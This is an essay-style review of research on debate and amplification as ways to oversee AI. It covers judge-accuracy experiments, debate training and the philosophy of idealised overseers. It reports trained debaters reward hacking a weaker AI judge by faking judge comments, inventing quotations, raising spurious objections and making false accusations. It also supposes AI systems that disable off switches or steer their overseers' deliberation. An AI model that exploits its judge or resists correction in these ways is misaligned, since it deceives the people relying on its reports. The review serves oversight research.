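Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several such judges and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, a statistically significant gain. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed significance, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Many of the judges probably knew the facts already, which left debate little room to help.

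To imitate the human participants, the researchers then instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60%, but Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs became slightly less accurate. The researchers told the judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so some of the differences may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

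Going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference to accuracy under any procedure, which fits the theory that a jury gains little from members who share a bias. When three copies of Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in a minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while judges in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in those panels different personal backgrounds to adopt, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

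*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weaker judge can label a stronger model's answers correctly, so that the labels could serve as rewards in training. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, for which a computer can check the answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed. The judge could see the problem, the solution and both sides' arguments. The consultancy version had no critic.

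Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, most of the gain came from better recognition of wrong solutions. Catching these matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

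The researchers propose two conditions to explain the split. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the researchers could not fully separate it from general differences in ability. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add mathematics problems and report that debate helps only when the weak judge is above some capability threshold.

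A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The judges in these experiments could inspect a complete solution to a fairly short problem, and did not have to follow a dispute through the thousands of subclaims that debate's theorems allow. Further rounds should matter more in disputes of that size.

### Training against a fixed judge

Training is a harder test of a judge, because a model rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes will produce more answers of the kind the judge gets wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking.

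*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training experiment, reports that judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after models were trained to debate. Training consultants to be convincing produced no such improvement.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tracked the judge's mistakes over a longer training run. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In debate, Bob first writes a short criticism. The judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives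 0.25. One model plays both Alice and Bob and learns from both roles, while the judge stays fixed.

In the baseline, Alice's rewards kept rising after her accuracy had begun to fall. She learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

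With debate, the judge continued to distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between them. The two-point gain over the baseline is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate its certainty. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse. However, the debate runs also used a learning rate a quarter as high, which may account for some of the delay before the judge's performance declined.

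The result also depended on a word limit for Bob. Without one, his criticisms grew longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

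In most runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more reward by attacking them. By the end of training he rarely conceded, so he never became the impartial critic that theory might lead one to hope for. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but she responded with capital letters and accusations of her own.

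In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob, the critic, for matching the answer key, and he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob's ability to recognise correct solutions was not enough, because the judge was either hard to persuade or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

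Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and others, who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. In that work, the solutions became more accurate, but the judge became easier to exploit because the critic learned to make spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, many of which the model could already solve before training. Both experiments show that the quality of the solutions and of the judge's verdicts can change independently, so developers who measured only one would miss problems with the other.

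### How far a score carries

Scoring judges against an answer key can give a company good reason to prefer one way of helping them. If junior engineers correctly classify 80% of designs with debate and 60% without it, the company should expect debate to help with similar designs. But the test doesn't measure how often the engineers would be right about a backdoor that an AI system invented, because people devised every backdoor in the test.

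The same score can also come from different kinds of judgement. If an AI system is right 80% of the time, an engineer who always accepts its opinion will score 80%, but so can one who examines the evidence and sometimes makes mistakes. If a later system hides backdoors on purpose, the first engineer will miss all of them, while the second may still find some. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a method does better than simply deferring to the AI, and whether its advantage holds for harder questions and more capable models.

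Researchers can make the questions harder only as long as someone can still supply the correct answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, high-quality human raters decided which sentences were accurate, so any mistake the raters shared would have counted as the truth. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and they think there may already be no good way to collect them in some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

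## Questions for which no answer key exists

Amplification and debate are meant for questions that nobody has answered, so the idealised overseer's conclusion has to serve as the answer. That works only if the overseer would reach a single conclusion, and whether there is one depends on why the answer key is missing.

### Why an answer key may be missing

Some questions have answers that would take too long to check. If a circuit's behaviour depends on 100 bits of input and memory, it can be in 2¹⁰⁰ different situations, and a machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Anyone who completed the test would get the same result, whatever order they tried the situations in. Once people agree on what counts as a backdoor, an idealised engineer with unlimited time and no blind spots could therefore reach only one verdict. The difficulty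 for amplification and debate is reaching that verdict with limited time and computation.

Other answers depend on events that haven't happened yet. A company may want to know whether an AI agent will misbehave in its first year of use. In a 2025 online discussion of the safety case based on debate, one commenter expected most important questions to require the overseer to forecast the effects of a proposed policy, such as releasing the next AI system. The commenter couldn't see how a debate could come close to proving anything about a system as complicated as the world.

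Waiting a year would show what the agent did, but not what probability of misbehaviour the overseer should have given beforehand. Suppose two idealised engineers see the same test result, which is five times as likely if the agent is going to misbehave as if it isn't. An engineer who started at 10% would move to 36%, and one who started at 30% would move to 68%. More evidence would usually bring them closer together, but the company has to decide with the evidence it has. The overseer's conclusion is therefore a single number only after someone has chosen a starting probability, much as Christiano's test of dominance needs a vantage point.

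For some questions, people also disagree about what would count as checking an answer. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether faster repairs justify a port through which an attacker might reach its equipment. Two engineers could agree about every fact, including everything that happens later, and still give different answers. Much of ethics and philosophy is like this, and so is part of science, where researchers may disagree about how strongly the same results support a theory. It is doubtful that the idealised overseer would reach one conclusion on these questions.

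### Ideal observers and informed selves

Philosophers faced this problem in ethics long before anyone proposed amplification. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. Firth didn't include knowledge of moral facts because the observer's approval was supposed to explain what makes an act right. Google DeepMind's definition of the ideal overseer, by contrast, relies on an undefined "correct decision". Richard Brandt objected to Firth in 1955 that two ideal observers might react differently to the same facts.

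In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method instead of an observer. People compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise whichever seem less secure until the two agree. He called the result reflective equilibrium and left open whether there is only one.

Other philosophers used idealisation to define what is good for a person as whatever that person would want with full information. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) recommended theories of this type as a starting point for giving machines values. Two philosophers had already raised serious objections to such theories.

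David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could hold all the relevant information at once. To know what a life is like, a person has to live it or come close, and some lives depend on ignorance of others. Someone who has tried a dozen careers can't experience what it is like to grow old in a closed religious community, unaware of what the world outside offers. If the person lives these lives one after another, each changes how the next feels. If they forget each life before starting the next, they still have to compare them all at the end, and it is unclear from whose point of view.

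Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's character affects what they can appreciate. A cautious person may learn every fact about mountaineering and still not see what draws people to it. An idealised version of that person who could appreciate every possible life equally well would have to be so different that it is hard to see why the original person should defer to them.

### The order in which arguments arrive

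Joe Carlsmith used to think that a person should probably value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why he came to doubt that this standard gives one authoritative answer.

One of his examples is Giovanni, who has three intuitions:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
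- There is no morally important difference between these cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third if he had to choose. If he instead had no such preference, and accepted each new claim only if it fitted what he already believed, he would keep whichever two he met first. Any of the three could come last, so he could end up with any of three moral outlooks, each consistent and reached without a factual mistake.

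Real people can go back and reconsider, so this is only a crude model of reflection. But if Giovanni reconsidered, he would need some way to decide which claim to drop, and his choice might depend on what he had been reading. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about the book may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it had opened their eyes. An idealised reader would eventually read everything, but might still reach different conclusions depending on whether they read this book first or last.

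People also start with different moral views. In a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, one reader suggests that people's basic norms leave most of their moral views undecided, and that their surroundings, especially what earns them status, determine the rest. The commenter adds that some people's surroundings push them to shield their views from further reflection. If HCH copied such a person, every copy would refuse to reconsider those views.

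### Choosing how to improve the person

A defender of the idealised overseer could try to specify the right kind of reflection, most obviously reflection with full information. Carlsmith points out how strange a fully informed person would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny flowing mirrors. This being says that the result is something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

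Information alone also doesn't resolve a conflict between values. If Giovanni can't decide which intuition to give up when he knows some of the facts, he may still be unable to decide when he knows the rest. Someone therefore has to add requirements, such as calm, empathy or a preference for simple principles, and each already favours some answers over others. Petersen (2020) raises a similar problem for machines in *Machines learning values*, observing that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard.

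A person asked to choose the procedure may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. If their present preference settles the matter, nothing can show that the preference was a mistake. Asking which procedure they would choose after reflection is circular, because it doesn't say how they should reflect. It also isn't enough that the person who emerges from a procedure endorses it. A good brainwasher could make the victim grateful for the treatment, so very different procedures could all pass this test.

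Carlsmith also considers what a person would want if ten copies of them thought for a thousand years, without taking any step that another ten copies would reject after checking it for a thousand years. This is close to HCH with a budget. He asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Developers of a practical procedure can reply that they have to stop somewhere. That reply doesn't work when the procedure is supposed to define the right answer, because a different stopping point may define a different answer.

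Carlsmith takes seriously the reply that different idealisation procedures might still reach similar conclusions, and that a standard can be useful without being perfectly precise. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by almost any standard he might adopt. Similarly, voters who can't agree on an election system can all reject one under which everybody loses. Where the idealised selves disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers and taking responsibility for choosing among them.

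An overseer could also use agreement among different idealisations. If engineers idealised in twelve different ways all rejected a computer design, a company would have good reason not to ship it. If they split six to six, the result of a majority vote would depend on which twelve ways of idealising an engineer the company had picked.

### What carries over from values to beliefs

Most of the philosophers above were writing about values, whereas amplification and debate also have to produce beliefs about circuits, drugs and AI systems. David Enoch, whom Carlsmith cites, explains why the difference matters. People trust a careful observer with a good clock to tell them the time because those conditions make the observer more likely to be right. The time doesn't depend on the observer's opinion, so if two supposedly ideal timekeepers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

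The same is true of the hidden command in the circuit. An engineer who reads the evidence in an unlucky order may miss it, but that is an error a better procedure would correct. It also doesn't matter if the procedure changes the engineer beyond recognition. Rosati objected that a transformed person may have no authority over the original person's values, but a good record of being right is enough reason to trust a transformed engineer about a circuit. Making the overseer more powerful is therefore attractive for questions of fact, but for questions of value each improvement makes it less clear that the overseer still speaks for the people it started from.

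Weighing evidence is an intermediate case. A drug either works or it doesn't, but scientists also have to decide how much to prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data slightly better. They can defend a preference for simplicity by showing that it has predicted well elsewhere. Carlsmith doubts that this defence justifies using the same standard for values, where there may be nothing to predict. The defence is stronger for beliefs, but it depends on the standard working as well on questions people can't check as on those they can.

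The order in which someone hears arguments also affects their beliefs in practice. A long-lived engineer who hears a persuasive but mistaken argument early may interpret everything afterwards in light of it. Whether unlimited reflection would undo this depends on how the engineer revises beliefs, which the phrase "unlimited time to reflect" alone leaves unspecified. Developers can at least test a way of revising beliefs on factual questions with known answers, but not on the question about the hospital's repair port.

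### An exact standard that may be wrong

A person who can't find the ideal way to reflect might still write down some way to reflect and use it. *Indirect normativity*, an encyclopedia-style entry, describes the general approach. Instead of listing an AI system's values, one specifies them by referring to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise version that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He called this the "not terrible" bar, and did not think his proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

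*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that the definition specifies a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's goal is whatever the person finally decides on. Nobody could work this out directly, but the definition is still exact, just as "the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰" is exact even though nobody can count them. A capable AI system might be able to estimate the answer.

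Christiano's reason for handing over the philosophy in this way was practical. In a summary for other researchers, he wrote that people threatened by catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave what philosophical work they can to someone with more time. In *Indirect decision theory*, he considered doing the same with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He thought the case for studying it immediately was weaker than people often assumed, and he wasn't convinced that AI systems couldn't take it over.

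The commenter who worried about status also liked the 2012 proposal because it assumes little about what morality is. If there are moral facts, the person in it has centuries to find them, and if there are none, the person can decide. But the definition gets a single answer because somebody chooses one brain and one environment, and another brain might produce a different goal. Because the definition is exact, other people can see which choices its designer made, but that doesn't show the choices were right.

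A wrong choice would do less harm if people could correct it later. One participant in an early discussion of the proposal argued that the first AI system's principles need only be good enough to allow fundamental correction as research continues. The overseer would then only have to recognise actions that would leave people unable to change their minds, which is easier than knowing the best outcome. Many different idealised people would probably agree about the clearest cases, such as an AI system that disables its own off switch. They would agree less about slow changes, such as an AI adviser gradually making its users so incurious that they might never want to correct it, even though they were still free to.

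Another commenter saw a danger in making a machine's goal depend on what a hypothetical person decides. If that person tries to predict the machine while deliberating, the machine's behaviour could affect the decision. The machine might then behave in whatever way would lead the person to choose an easy goal.

Christiano later worried that an AI system capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition. A smaller worry was that people in an artificial environment might reach worse conclusions than real people, or simply different ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report he co-wrote, therefore uses a different definition. People in the real world, protected by an AI system, pass the decision to people who live slightly later and are much like them, and those people pass it on again. Each person says what they want from their own future, so nobody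 has to evaluate a world they don't live in.

This keeps the judges closer to real people, but Christiano noticed that it gives them a reason to keep quiet. Someone far down the chain may realise that an earlier decision was bad, but if they report it, the AI system may choose a different future in which they never exist. He said it wasn't clear how to handle this. Carlsmith describes the more general problem that people shaped by a procedure may have reasons to approve of it that are unrelated to its merits.

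### Whether philosophy is too slow

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has for years raised this problem with people who work on debate. In the 2025 discussion of the safety case, he argued that philosophy is how people deal with questions unlike any they have faced before. Philosophy is very slow and may be hard for machine-learning systems to learn. A judge could easily face such a question in a debate, and might then give a confused answer, need far more time than planned, or fall for an argument that works on people only because it is unfamiliar.

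Irving broadly agreed, and suggested replacing some human answers with formal rules. Dai replied that philosophy moves too slowly for anyone to become confident in such rules soon. He cited two formal theories that had looked good but turned out to have flaws: decision theory, and Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by favouring the shortest computer programs that fit the evidence.

Irving thought these theories had held up much as Newton's physics has. Newton's physics is wrong, but it works well over a wide range, and physicists noticed where it failed long before they had a better theory. An AI system might know a better theory that people can't understand. People could still use the old one, and debate could help them recognise questions outside its range, which the system would then decline to answer. Irving acknowledged that this is acceptable only if success doesn't depend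 on having the perfect theory, as it might in a contest between rival AI systems.

It is easier to tell where Newton's theory applies than where a moral theory does. Relativity changes a moving clock's rate by about half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light, and by about 0.005% at a hundredth, so an overseer can tell from the speed whether Newton's theory is accurate enough. Moral theories have no similar scale. As Dai pointed out, nobody can formally describe where philosophical theories are right. Philosophers do know puzzles on which each theory fails, so an overseer could at least refuse questions that resemble them, but new AI systems may well raise questions that don't resemble any known puzzle.

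Dai also argued that philosophy depends on its history, because people who accept a bad argument are then hard to talk out of it. As evidence, he cited the split between analytic and continental philosophy and the confident disagreements within the analytic tradition. He hoped that people could still make progress if left alone, but thought the process too fragile to withstand much outside pressure. Lasting disagreement is weaker evidence than he suggested, because it could also mean that the questions are hard or have no single answer. But the worry about outside pressure remains whatever explains the disagreement. If a judge keeps whichever two of Giovanni's claims they hear first, a debater can decide the verdict by choosing the order of the arguments.

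A commenter other than Irving replied differently. They distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only weigh competing intuitions and decide. The commenter expected the first kind to cause trouble in technical subjects before it did in philosophy, and hoped for methods that would work in both. They placed ethics and decision theory in the second kind. The commenter shared the fear that people might solve the technical problem and then waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly, but considered choosing how to deliberate a completely separate problem from making debate work.

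Debate's theorems separate the two problems by taking human judgements as given, however confused people are about ethics. In practice the problems are harder to separate, because a debate is itself a way of deliberating, in which opponents with something to gain choose what material the judge sees and in what order. Once people rely on debate to think through contested questions, its designers have partly chosen how those people deliberate.

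Irving was more optimistic than Dai, though not at all confident. He thought the hard philosophical problems were somewhat more likely to be solved, and he expected AI systems to be more useful if they weren't solved. Dai has continued to work on the subject. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether people must understand how philosophy works before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-term future.

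### Judging safety research

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Irving at UK AISI, argues that AI safety research also contains contested questions. If so, developers could not avoid such questions by using debate only to supervise technical work like safety research.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, for which experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is a fuzzy task, but people do it reliably, so their answers are a good training signal. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

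The main example is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that a new AI agent is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Developers can't find this out by giving the agent a chance to cause a disaster. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and then decide how much the results reveal about the new agent. Physicists have often recovered from bad judgements of this sort. For example, they widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. But a company that wrongly judged an agent to be safe might release it before anyone found the mistake.

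The assessment also has to combine many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is safe, and that all rely on the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that the agent is dangerous. If the theory is right, a safe agent has a 90% chance of getting good results in each paper's tests, and a dangerous agent has a 30% chance. If the ten results were independent, ten good results would multiply the odds of safety by 3¹⁰, leaving about one chance in 59,000 that the agent is dangerous.

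Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a dangerous agent passes the tests as easily as a safe one. The same ten papers then leave a one in 11 chance that the agent is dangerous, and a hundred such papers would barely reduce it. If the reviewer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the theory is wrong, the chance that the agent is dangerous falls to about one in 101. The assessment depends almost entirely on a number that none of the papers measured, so two careful reviewers could read them all, find no mistakes, and still disagree by a factor of nine.

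Papers can share assumptions in obvious ways, such as by using the same technique, or in subtler ones. Suppose each of three papers has an even chance of being wrong, the first two are independent of each other, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Someone who checked the papers in pairs would find no connection, but all three would be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become wrong at the same time.

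Amplification and debate would split the assessment into smaller questions. One might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model is to the new agent, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and they say that nobody knows how often this holds in safety research. The parts are probably easier to judge in the case of the ten papers, because a reviewer can check one experiment's statistics more reliably than they can estimate the risk from an agent. Combining the parts is no easier than before, since it still requires a judgement about the theory they share.

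Existing protocols offer little help with recombining the answers, according to the UK AISI paper, because they treat that step as straightforward. Prover-estimator debate allows for mistakes that occur together, since its stability test covers every possible arrangement of errors. But if ten papers support a conclusion, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they may all be wrong together, the test can't show that the conclusion has less than a 10% chance of being wrong. That risk is too high to justify releasing a dangerous kind of agent.

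A smaller body of evidence would be easier to combine. An AI agent could pick out the most important papers, but the reviewer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of the whole collection. Researchers would score these studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. Because the score would measure faithfulness to the original papers, the new studies could score very well even if they repeated a false theory that all the originals relied on.

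In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating experiments than conceptual work, where people can often do little to evaluate an idea except think about it. He expects AI systems that automate experiments to help a great deal with the conceptual work by testing and improving methods of oversight. Any such test needs an answer key, and UK AISI's researchers propose using finished research projects whose results appeared after the end of a model's training data. A team could ask people to judge a project with the model's help, without showing them the results, and then compare their verdict with what happened. This would measure judgement on research questions the field was able to settle, which may be easier than those still open.
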